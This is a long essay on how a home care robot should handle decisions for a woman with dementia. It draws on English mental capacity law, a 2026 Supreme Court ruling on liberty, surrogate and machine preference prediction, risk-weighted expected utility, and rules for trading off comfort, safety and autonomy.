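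Even a good automatic test would often raise false flags about someone who usually has capacity. Suppose the robot's test detects 90% of the nights when Mrs Lind lacks capacity for this decision, and wrongly flags 10% of the nights when she has it. If she lacks capacity on 40 nights out of 200, the robot flags 36 of those and 16 of the other 160, so 69% of its flags are right. Earlier in her illness, when she lacks capacity on only 10 nights out of 200, it flags 9 of those and 19 of the other 190. Only 32% of its flags are then right, so without other evidence, she probably has capacity on a flagged night.

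### Deciding in her best interests

If Mrs Lind can't make the decision tonight, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers so many kinds of decision that it provides a checklist instead of defining "best interests", according to its explanatory notes.

Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the decision-maker can't rely merely on Mrs Lind's age or appearance, or on a condition or behaviour that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions. The decision-maker also has to consider whether and when Mrs Lind is likely to regain capacity. She will probably be clear again by morning, so the decision about whether to get rid of the kettle can wait until then, but the decision about her tea has to be made tonight. The decision-maker must also help her take part as fully as possible. Even on a bad night, Mrs Lind can choose the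 cup and pour the milk.

Her past and present wishes and feelings count too, especially anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity. So do the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably have influenced her. NICE, which issues guidance to the English health service, recommends in *Quality statement 4* consulting her family, carers and advocates. Before acting, the decision-maker must consider whether a less restrictive way would work just as well.

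By this checklist, walking beside Mrs Lind seems better than fetching her tea. She has always wanted to make it herself, and holding her arm restricts her less than keeping her in a chair. If she pulls away, the Act allows restraint only if whoever restrains her reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only if it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

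| Step | What a robot could do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Presume capacity | Accept her "no" by default | Decide what evidence is enough to doubt it |
| Help her decide | Improve the light, explain simply, ask again ten minutes later | Find out why she is worse tonight, such as an infection |
| Test her capacity | Ask questions and record her exact answers | Judge whether she is weighing the facts or only repeating them |
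| Judge her best interests | Report what she has said and done on clear days | Consult the family and weigh conflicting considerations |
| Restrict her less | Offer an arm before blocking her way | Decide in advance whether it may ever use force |

The judgement in the third column doesn't always require a doctor. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward daily decisions, though harder ones may need a health professional. But at midnight the robot may be alone with the person. The Act was written for human assessors who can form reasonable beliefs and answer for them, so the people who set a robot's rules should make as many of these judgements as possible before it has to act alone.

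### Consent and liberty after the 2026 ruling

A robot that follows Mrs Lind from room to room and keeps the front door locked might also deprive her of her liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits this only under a procedure set by law, with access to a court. After the 2014 case *Cheshire West*, British courts applied an "acid test" of whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lawyers generally assumed that anyone who lacked capacity to decide about her living arrangements could not validly consent to them.

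In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision. Courts must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions and how normal the setting is. Someone without legal capacity may still give "valid consent" to confinement if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can show whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer that she consents.

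The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) points out that this consent does not cover care and treatment, and that the Act's requirements have not changed. If Mrs Lind smiles when the robot takes her arm, her smile doesn't replace the test of capacity or the best-interests checklist.

The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance doesn't automatically mean consent. It tells assessors to look at what a person says and does, speak to family and staff, and visit several times if necessary. They should watch for sedating medicines, perceived pressure, fear of consequences, and a wish not to be a burden. A robot could record that Mrs Lind tried the front door twice or pushed its arm away. It would find it much harder to tell whether she is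 content or afraid that complaining will put her in a nursing home. If a person in care sometimes seems content and sometimes seems to object, as Mrs Lind might, the guidance recommends referring the case to the local authority or the Court of Protection.

Three charities, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…’*. They fear that fewer people will get independent reviews and advocates. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* (2026) describes an early case under the new test, in which carers continuously supervised a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities, restricted his access to the community and physically redirected him when necessary. The judge found that he had not validly consented, but that his carers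 were not depriving him of his liberty, since the restrictions were protective and fairly normal for someone with his needs.

The charities' worry is especially serious with robots, because the robot that restricts a person could also supply most of the evidence that she is happy. Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response* (2026) reports that the government plans more guidance this autumn but has announced no change to the legislation.

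### Will and preferences

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further than English law in relying on what the person wants. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions, on an equal basis with others. States must give people the support they need to use this capacity, and any safeguards must respect their "rights, will and preferences".

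In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should stop letting others make decisions for disabled adults based on an objective standard of best interests. It said that if supporters can't find out what a person wants after serious efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Under the English Act, Mrs Lind's wishes are one item on a checklist, and someone else can override them to keep her safe, whereas on the committee's view her safety matters when it is part of what she wants.

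This avoids a familiar abuse, in which carers claim that whatever is convenient for them is in her best interests. But her will and her preferences can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests reading "will" as a person's deeply held commitments and "preferences" as her present inclinations. Mrs Lind may be deeply committed to staying out of hospital and still want to cross the hall alone tonight. Whoever interprets her wishes has to favour one of these, and someone who is frightened for her may favour safety while believing they are only following her will. The English checklist at least requires decision-makers to admit that they are making a judgement of their own.

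### How well relatives predict a person's choices

Substituted judgement, in which a relative or other surrogate tries to decide as the person would have, is closer to the UN standard than best interests is. Suppose Mrs Lind refused every arm she was offered before her illness, but now reaches for the robot's on confused nights. Substituted judgement might favour leaving her alone, because she would once have insisted on it. Under best interests, her present wish for an arm also counts, and it seems cruel to ignore it.

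The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier, competent decisions should carry great weight, even if she later seems content with something else. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice the interests of the person now living with dementia. Dworkin's view is most persuasive when a decision expresses what someone's whole life was about, which refusing an arm to lean on in the hallway probably seldom does.

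Even people who accept substituted judgement need to know whether surrogates can apply it. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that tested this. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the studies asked patients whether they would want particular treatments in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked surrogates to predict the patients' answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

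*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health and 58% when it involved dementia. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or prolong life, so the figures don't show how well Mrs Lind's daughter would predict a choice about tea. She has more to go on with tea, because she has seen her mother make it many times and has probably never seen her consider a ventilator.

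Surrogates may misjudge a patient's wishes partly because they imagine themselves in the patient's place. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to choose much as they did. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors reflect a different attitude to risk, even when the surrogate is trying to follow the partner's wishes. So a cautious daughter might tell the robot to keep Mrs Lind seated, believing her mother would agree.

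The review found no improvement in surrogates' accuracy from single informal conversations, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that formally appointed surrogates do not seem to be more accurate than others. The role can also harm surrogates. *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* notes higher rates of depression and post-traumatic stress among those whose decisions affect a patient's survival.

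### Predicting choices by machine

These errors led Annette Rid and David Wendler to formally propose a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, religion and education to estimate what a patient who can't decide would most probably want. The estimate is meant to help surrogates and doctors, who would still make the decision. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues think the existing evidence suggests that such a model might well be more accurate than most next of kin.

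Critics object that a robot that predicts a person's wishes from survey data would decide for her based on what other people want. Suppose a survey found that 70% of women like Mrs Lind would take a robot's arm at night. A robot that always followed the majority would be right about those women, but every night it would fail the same minority whose wishes differ. A relative also makes mistakes, but she tries to work out what one particular woman would want.

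Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor (P4 for short), a language model further trained on material from the patient's own life so that it could imitate her preferences and values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against the idea. For example, if Mrs Lind's old messages never mention walking at night, a model trained on them has little evidence of her preference and is unhelpful. If they do mention it, her daughter can read them herself, so the model is unnecessary.

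That isn't quite decisive, because a model might find a pattern in thousands of small remarks that nobody has time to read. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the predictor's proposers accept that some of their published critics' concerns have weight but deny that these are reasons not to develop it. They still describe it as something to be realised, so its accuracy has yet to be shown. Testing it will also be difficult, because nobody can check what an incapacitated patient wants at the time. Researchers would probably have to compare the predictions with what people say while they can still decide, as the studies of relatives did.

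A home robot could make a much simpler prediction from its own records. It might report that Mrs Lind refused its arm on 41 of the last 50 evenings when she was clear-headed. This would be useful evidence of her wishes, but it would be a mistake to treat it as her consent tonight. Unlike a patient in a coma, she will probably be clear-headed again tomorrow, and somebody can ask her then.

### What advance instructions can settle

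On a good morning, Mrs Lind could tell the robot what to do on her bad nights. She might ask it to turn on the hall light whenever she gets up, remind her once that she is unsteady, and let her carry on if she can say that she might fall. If she can't say that, it should walk beside her and offer its arm. It should never lie to her about the kettle, and it should ring her daughter if she tries to leave the house.

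In English law, a valid advance decision to refuse a particular treatment binds doctors when the circumstances it describes arise. A note about a robot's arm, however, is normally only a written statement of wishes, which anyone deciding in Mrs Lind's best interests must consider but may depart from. She could also use a lasting power of attorney to appoint someone, perhaps her daughter, to make care decisions when she can't. The robot could then call the person she appointed, who would still have to follow the best-interests checklist.

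Capacity also helps with a conflict that the preference theory left open. Mrs Lind tells the robot at noon to insist on the frame, and at midnight she tells it to leave her alone. If she has capacity at midnight, she has changed her mind, and the robot should leave her alone. If she lacks it, the noon instruction deserves much more weight, but her distress at midnight still counts. The robot can't work out from the noon instruction whether she has capacity at midnight. It also has to allow for things she did not foresee, such as a sprained wrist that makes its usual grip painful.

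The hardest instruction would be "hold on to me even if I shout at you". In its favour, it is her own decision and closely resembles the insurance Gerald Dworkin had in mind, but the woman who feels the grip may be terrified and not remember agreeing to it. The robot could reasonably follow her instructions about lights, reminders and company even when she grumbles, and use force only against a serious danger that she had named herself, such as walking out into the snow. For the ordinary walk to the kitchen, she would also have to say how likely a bad fall must be before the robot may hold her, because "only if it's dangerous" would be too vague for it to follow.

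## Weighing a small chance of serious harm

Before a robot can follow an instruction such as "hold on to me only if it's dangerous", someone has to decide how small a chance of a bad fall is worth guarding against. Mrs Lind's chance of a serious fall on any one night is tiny, but a broken hip would be terrible. To weigh the two, the robot would need to know how likely each outcome is and how much she values it. Many philosophers think it would also need to know her risk attitude, the weight she gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability and value.

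### Why values and probabilities are not enough

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a choice between two treatments for a life-threatening illness. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it. Neither affects the quality of her life, and she values each remaining year equally.

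A patient loses 1.8 years on average with Treatment 2, slightly less than the two she would lose with Treatment 1. A risk-neutral patient, who considers only the average, would choose Treatment 2. A risk-averse patient will accept a somewhat worse average to avoid the worst outcomes, so she might choose Treatment 1 to rule out losing 18 years. Both choices seem reasonable. If they are, a doctor could know every probability and exactly how much the patient values each year, and still not know which treatment to give her.

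### Expected utility

The standard theory of rational choice tells people to pick the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = p(o₁)·u(o₁) + p(o₂)·u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ)·u(oₙ)

Here, a is an option and o₁ to oₙ are its possible outcomes. Each outcome has a probability, p(o), and a utility, u(o), which measures how much the person values that outcome. If each lost year counts as −1, Treatment 1 scores −2 and Treatment 2 scores 0.1 × (−18), or −1.8.

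A defender of the theory can still account for the patient who chooses Treatment 1. If every year counts equally, losing 18 years is nine times as bad as losing two. If losing 18 years were more than ten times as bad for her, Treatment 1 would have the higher expected utility. But she has said that she values every year equally, so these utilities would reflect her caution as well as how much she values the outcomes.

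Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, distinguishes two reasons for preferring a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice prefers it because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices in the same way, by giving the second $50 a lower utility than the first.

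The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this leads to absurd results when the stakes are higher. Suppose that, however rich she is, a woman would refuse a coin flip in which she could lose $100 or win $110. If her only reason were the falling utility of extra money, she would also have to refuse a coin flip in which she could lose $1,000, no matter how much she could win. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip that could win them a billion dollars.

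### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, which represents a person's risk attitude separately. For an option with two possible outcomes, it is:

REU(a) = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worse outcome, since the person will get at least that much. It then adds the extra utility of the better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person gives the possible improvement less weight than its probability.

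A simple risk-averse function is r(p) = p². With it, Treatment 2 scores −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42. This is worse than −2, so the patient prefers to lose two years for certain. Since p² is the chance of getting the better outcome twice in a row, she values an option as if she would try it twice and keep only the worse result.

With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the increase in utility to each better outcome in turn, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. In one of Buchak's examples, a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. If utility equals dollars, its value is 1 + r(½) × 1 + r(¼) × 2. This comes to 2 for a risk-neutral person and about 1.38 for someone who squares the probabilities.

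The theory also explains a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No set of utilities fits both preferences, because each choice involves the same trade of an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Anyone who maximises expected utility must make that trade both times or neither. But with r(p) = p², raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% adds about 0.02 to its weight, whereas raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.002. A person who weights chances this way can therefore reasonably take the certain $1 million in one choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other.

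### Mrs Lind's walk in numbers

Suppose that walking to the kitchen alone and making her own tea is worth 100 to Mrs Lind. The same trip is worth 96 with the robot holding her arm, and having the robot fetch the tea is worth 93. A serious fall is worth −8,000. The chance of one is 1 in 2,000 if she walks alone and 1 in 10,000 if the robot goes with her. For simplicity, assume that fetching the tea carries no risk, although a shaky robot could scald her.

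Walking alone has an expected utility of 0.9995 × 100 − 0.0005 × 8,000, or 95.95. With the risk function r(p) = p², its value falls to −8,000 + 0.9995² × 8,100, or 91.90.

| | Expected utility, r(p) = p | Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | Very risk-averse, r(p) = p⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her walk alone | **95.95** | 91.90 | 83.81 |
| Walk beside her, holding her arm | 95.19 | **94.38** | 92.76 |
| Fetch the tea | 93 | 93 | **93** |

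The three people agree on every value and probability, but a different option is best for each of them. Squaring the probability of a safe walk almost exactly doubles the weight of a fall, which is enough to make the robot's arm worthwhile. With r(p) = pᵏ, walking alone is best if k is below about 1.2, accepting the arm is best if k is between about 1.2 and 3.7, and having the tea fetched is best if k is higher.

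Small changes in the estimates can change the ranking by expected utility. If Mrs Lind's chance of falling while walking alone were 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 2,000, walking alone would score only 94.94, and the arm would rank first even without risk aversion. It would take more than 100,000 nights of counting her falls to tell those two probabilities apart. The ranking depends just as much on the value assigned to a serious fall. At −8,000, a serious fall cancels out the value of 81 good cups of tea, and the women in Sydney who rated life after a hip fracture would surely have thought that too few. At −10,000, the arm narrowly beats walking alone by expected utility, and at −30,000, fetching the tea narrowly beats the arm.

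The robot also cannot tell Mrs Lind's attitude to risk from her behaviour alone. If she always takes the arm, she may be risk-averse, dread a broken hip more than the robot assumed, or think she is less steady than she is. Telling her the true probability of a fall would help only in the last case.

### Objections to risk weighting

Defenders of expected utility usually start from axioms, rules about how a rational person's preferences must fit together, and show that anyone who follows them all maximises expected utility. Buchak's theory has to give up some of these rules. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that Rachael Briggs and Richard Pettigrew have pointed out the drawbacks of doing so, and that Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have questioned whether the theory can account for choices like Allais's.

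The robot still needs the risk function even if it counts anxiety as part of the outcome. If Mrs Lind is anxious all the way to the kitchen, the walk is worse for her even if she doesn't fall, and the robot should lower its value from 100. If the robot also used r to represent her anxiety, it would count it twice. But people can be cautious without being anxious. Bob may prefer a certain $50 to the coin flip because he calmly judges that being sure of getting something is a better way to get what he wants.

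The argument that maximising expected utility works best in the long run, because good and bad luck tend to average out, is a poor reason for Mrs Lind to ignore the risk of a broken hip. If she breaks her hip on the ninth night, she may not have enough later nights to make up for it. The argument is much more persuasive for someone who decides for thousands of people at once.

### One night and a whole policy

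A robot's setting usually applies every night, so a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious fall each night adds up. If Mrs Lind always walks alone and each night's risk is independent of the others, her chance of at least one serious fall in a year is 1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵, or about 17%. With the robot holding her arm, it is about 4%. Someone who would dismiss a risk of 1 in 2,000 might well hesitate at 1 in 6, so a robot should tell her both the nightly and yearly risks before she chooses a setting.

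By expected utility, walking alone is still slightly better over a year, as it was for one night, so the yearly figure doesn't by itself show that she should take the arm. Walking alone is worth 4 points more on every night that goes well, or about 1,460 points over a year, while the extra falls subtract about 1,180 points on average.

The designer of a robot faces a much larger gamble than any one user does. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether a machine acts for the individual user or for people such as designers and regulators, who control the choices of many machines. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. If the machine acts for the user, it should handle risk roughly as she would after reflection. If it acts for the designer, Thoma argues, it should be risk-neutral, because the designer can be almost certain that this will have better results overall.

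In one of Thoma's examples, a machine that coordinates rescues can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, which seems reasonable. But if a designer has to settle 100 such cases in advance, always saving the one will save exactly 100 people. Always taking the chance will save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so the cautious policy would then seem unreasonable.

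The same thing happens with Mrs Lind's robot. Take a designer who is as risk-averse as someone who squares the probabilities. If she treats one user's whole year as a single gamble, the arm is still better, at about 94.4 points a night against 92.5 for walking alone. If she treats a year for 100 users as a single gamble, walking alone is better, at about 95.4 against 95.0. Her values, probabilities and risk function are the same in both calculations. Only the number of nights she considers together has changed. (These figures assume that users keep walking after a fall and that the values of different nights simply add up.)

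On the figures above, 1,000 users would have about 183 serious falls a year if they walked alone, and about 37 if their robots held their arms. A designer who thinks those extra 146 falls are too many should reconsider the value she has given a fall, because making the robot risk-averse about each separate walk would be a clumsy way to correct a value that was too low.

As Thoma says, designers already tend to make machines risk-neutral by having them maximise expected reward, often without treating this as a choice. Doing so amounts to taking the designer's side of the moral proxy problem. One of Thoma's examples is a nursing robot that has to decide whether a symptom justifies calling a human nurse.

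Thoma does not settle the problem. Acting for the user respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but probably leads to worse results overall. Acting for the designer gives companies control over choices people used to make for themselves, and users may have to live with choices they would not have made.

For a robot in someone's home, the argument for the designer's view is weaker than in the rescue case. Luck averages out only if the risks are independent, but a faulty software update could loosen every robot's grip on the same night. The rescue case also has lives at stake on both sides, and nobody knows in advance who will benefit. Mrs Lind bears the risk of her own walk, and fewer falls or better evenings in other people's homes don't compensate her for a broken hip. The designer's view is more useful for estimating how likely falls are, which no single household could do.

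### Whose risk attitude should count

When Mrs Lind can decide for herself, she can apply her own attitude to risk. The robot still needs an attitude to risk for its default settings, any advice it gives, and nights when she lacks capacity. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes three positions on whose attitude someone should use when choosing for another person.

| Position | Who defends it | Main reason |
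|---|---|---|
| Any reasonable attitude, including the chooser's own | Luc Bovens | The chooser has to answer for what happens |
| One required attitude | Buchak, when the person's own attitude is unknown | Nobody can reasonably complain that someone was too careful with her |
| The person's own attitude | Buchak, when it is known; Julian Jonker | It helps to determine what is in her interests, or respects her autonomy |

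Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves. Mrs Lind's daughter, for example, might say she can't risk her mother breaking a hip while in her care. Thoma points out that if the daughter is worried about how guilty she would feel, she is no longer choosing purely for her mother. And if the person choosing gets to decide how much risk to accept, it is unclear why the daughter may be more cautious than her mother but never bolder.

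Buchak would have the robot follow Mrs Lind's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, report Buchak's example of a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to go without.

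Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also complain about losing the chance of something good. An overcautious financial adviser who leaves a client without a comfortable retirement has deprived her of something she values. Assuming that losses matter much more than missed gains is already risk-averse. The objection is even stronger in Mrs Lind's case. If r(p) = p⁴ counts as reasonable, Buchak's rule would have the robot fetch the tea for everyone whose attitude to risk it doesn't know, and some of them could reasonably complain that it had kept them in their chairs.

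Whether a robot ought to follow Mrs Lind's own attitude to risk depends partly on what a risk attitude is. Suppose she would have wanted the arm, but the robot doesn't offer it and she gets to the kitchen safely. On Buchak's view, a risk attitude is a way of pursuing one's aims, rather than a belief or a desire. Mrs Lind got everything she was aiming for, so it is hard to say that the robot made her worse off. Other philosophers, including Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, think people care about the chances themselves. On their view, she lost something even though nothing went wrong, because she valued being at low risk.

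The usual reasons for following someone's values also apply to her risk attitude if people care about chances in themselves, but the case is less clear if they don't. Thoma compares a purely instrumental risk attitude to a shopper's habit of taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for her wouldn't have to copy. Risk attitudes seem more personal than that, since people often see boldness or caution as part of their character, but a cautious person might not mind if someone acting for her is a little bolder than she is.

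A simpler reason for the robot to follow Mrs Lind's own attitude to risk is that she will have to live with the broken hip or the lost walk, and on most days she can tell the robot which worries her more. If nobody knows her attitude, the robot should find out rather than assume extreme caution. Until it does, it could offer its arm and accept her answer, which would be a better default than fetching the tea for her.

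### How people choose for others

Psychologists have studied whether people are more cautious when they choose for someone else. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, combined 78 results from 49 studies, with 7,576 participants in all. They found no overall difference between choices for oneself and for others, but the size and direction of the difference varied with the kind of decision and how the researchers presented it.

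In medical decisions, people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves. This can lead them to intervene more or less, depending on whether the danger comes from intervening or from doing nothing. They are more likely to choose a treatment for someone else to avoid a painful or deadly illness, but also more likely to refuse a treatment that could kill the patient. Likewise, a cautious daughter might have the robot hold Mrs Lind's arm, or forbid it to touch her mother if she thought the robot might trip her.

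Social values theory, the subject of Stone, Choi and colleagues' *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (2013), predicts that people take more risks for others than for themselves where society admires risk-taking, and fewer where it admires caution, as with physical safety. If the theory is right, relatives and carers who set a robot's level of caution will probably set it higher than they would for themselves.

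People also don't seem to follow Buchak's rule of choosing as the other person would. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) combined earlier studies and found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose on those people's behalf. So Mrs Lind's daughter may tell the robot to take her mother's arm even if she knows that her mother would walk alone. A designer who wants the robot to follow Mrs Lind's attitude should ask the daughter what her mother would choose, not which setting the daughter would like.

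### The proxy and the off-the-shelf tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models for AI systems that act on someone's behalf. A proxy represents its user and should copy her risk attitude as closely as possible. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, so its developer sets its risk attitude or strictly limits the user's choice. She can still choose among several versions, as an investor chooses between cautious and aggressive funds after comparing their past returns and worst losses.

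As a proxy, Mrs Lind's robot would learn when she wants its arm and offer it then. As a tool, it might come with cautious, moderate and bold settings. For each setting, the developer could publish how often people fell, how often the robot offered help, and how often people told it to go away. Without the last figure, the cautious setting would nearly always look best.

A developer could also choose something between these two, such as letting the robot learn its user's attitude but ruling out extreme ones, or giving it a default that she could adjust only partly. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers have their own reasons to limit the choice, because they share responsibility for what their systems do and may face lawsuits or lose customers' trust. For a care robot, these reasons probably favour too much caution, since a manufacturer is much more likely to be sued over a broken hip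 than for stopping someone from making tea.

The proxy model seems better for walks to the kitchen, because Mrs Lind bears most of the risk and can say what she wants. The tool model suits matters she can't easily judge, such as how hard the robot can grip without bruising her. But a proxy needs good information about her attitude to risk, which is hard to get.

### Finding out a person's attitude to risk

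Economists often measure risk attitudes with imaginary lotteries. In a version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one pays more on average in the first four choices, but the riskier one pays increasingly more from the fifth choice on. A risk-neutral person therefore switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice, and a risk-averse person switches later. Depending on the conditions, Holt and Laury classed 56% to 81% of people as risk-averse and 6% to 15% as risk-seeking.

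These tests show that risk aversion is common, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using them to set up a personal assistant. The results change with the stakes, the probabilities and the method, and imaginary choices are poor predictors of real ones. No single theory fits everyone's behaviour either. The same person may buy insurance, which suggests caution, and lottery tickets, which suggest boldness. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore don't want developers to build Buchak's formula, or any other, into an assistant as the true account of how its user chooses. The formula can show how a risk attitude affects the choice about Mrs Lind's tea, but she has no exact value of k for the robot to discover.

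In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found that asking people how willing they were to take risks in general gave a fairly reliable picture of their attitude. Whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed were also informative. A single general trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's risk attitudes, so a person's attitude can still differ considerably between areas of life. For example, someone who has always taken risks with money may be cautious on the stairs.

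A designer could also start from the average for people of the same age and sex, but this has the same drawback as predicting a patient's wishes from surveys. The robot would do better to begin by asking Mrs Lind a few plain questions about walking, such as whether she would rather do things her own way and risk a fall, or have help she doesn't always need. It could then watch how often she takes its arm and ask her why.

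Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an assistant should also check with its user after a bad outcome, by telling her how likely it was and asking whether she still wants the assistant to make such decisions. Mrs Lind's robot could do this after a stumble. It should ask her again a few days later, when she may be less frightened.

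## Rules for combining comfort, safety and autonomy

Even a robot that knows Mrs Lind's attitude to risk has to weigh her comfort against her autonomy. The values of 100, 96 and 93 for her three ways of getting tea each combined everything she cares about into one number. More often, a robot would start with a separate score for each goal and need a rule for choosing between options based on those scores. Suppose it scores her options out of 10 for comfort, safety (here, protection from falls) and autonomy, on a night when she would put up with its arm but has not agreed to let it fetch the tea.

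| | Comfort | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her walk alone | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Walk beside her, holding her arm | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Fetch the tea | 9 | 10 | 2 |

### Four rules and what they choose

A weighted sum multiplies each goal's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. A strict priority order compares the options on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break a tie. A hard constraint removes every option that breaches a limit, and the robot then picks the best of the rest on some other goal. A maximin rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest.

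| Rule | Walk alone | Accompanied | Fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5.7 | 5.7 | **7.0** |
| Weighted sum, with 0.2 for comfort, 0.3 for safety, 0.5 for autonomy | **6.7** | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Priority order, autonomy first | **10** | 5 | 2 |
| Priority order, safety first | 3 | 6 | **10** |
| Safety at least 5, then most autonomy | Excluded | **5** | 2 |
| Raise the lowest score | 3 | **5** | 2 |

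The weighted sum requires the most information. It needs a weight for each goal and scores whose differences are comparable, so that going from 3 to 6 on safety is worth as much as going from 6 to 9. Its main fault is that enough of one good can make up for any loss of another. With equal weights, the robot would still fetch the tea even if doing so scored 0 for autonomy.

A priority order needs only a ranking of the goals and a ranking of the options on each goal. Sorell and Draper's framework resembles a priority order because it normally puts autonomy first, but it makes an exception for major harm. A strict order allows no exceptions, so if safety came first, the robot would fetch the tea even if the accompanied walk scored 9.9 for safety and 10 for everything else.

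Someone has to choose the limit for a hard constraint, and that choice can determine what the robot does. If the minimum safety score is 3 or lower, Mrs Lind walks alone. If it is above 3 but no higher than 6, the robot holds her arm, and if it is above 6, the robot fetches the tea. Several constraints together may rule out every option, as would happen if the robot required a safety score above 6 and an autonomy score of at least 6.

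Choosing the option whose lowest score is highest requires no weights or limits, but it treats a 5 for autonomy as equally bad as a 5 for safety. Only the lowest score counts, so an option with 5.1 on every goal would beat one with 10 for comfort, 10 for safety and 5 for autonomy.

If autonomy is a limit on what the robot may do, and not just one of the things that are good for Mrs Lind, a hard constraint can express it but a weighted sum can't, because in a sum enough comfort can outweigh overruling her. Under a constraint that the robot may never choose an option that overrules her, it can't fetch the tea tonight, however high the other scores are.

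### Why no weights pick the accompanied walk

The accompanied walk is a reasonable compromise, and neither of the other two options beats it on every goal, but no set of weights can give it the highest weighted sum. It scores 6 for comfort, 6 for safety and 5 for autonomy, while the other two options average 6.5, 6.5 and 6. Because these averages are higher on every goal, the average of the two options' weighted sums is higher than the accompanied walk's whatever the weights, so at least one of the two must beat it.

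Adjusting the weights therefore makes the robot jump from one extreme to the other. Suppose comfort and safety always have equal weight. The robot fetches the tea when autonomy's weight is below 3/7, or about 0.43, and lets her walk alone when it is above that. At the switch, both options score about 6.3, while the compromise, the accompanied walk, scores about 5.6. Adjusting the weights never makes the robot choose the compromise.

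This problem also arises in multi-objective optimisation, the search for good solutions when there are several goals. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one goal without being worse on another, and the set of such options is the Pareto front. All three of Mrs Lind's options are on it. A weighted sum can miss options where the front curves inwards, as it does at the accompanied walk. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), 100 runs of a weighted-sum method found only the extreme solutions to a problem with an inward-curving front.

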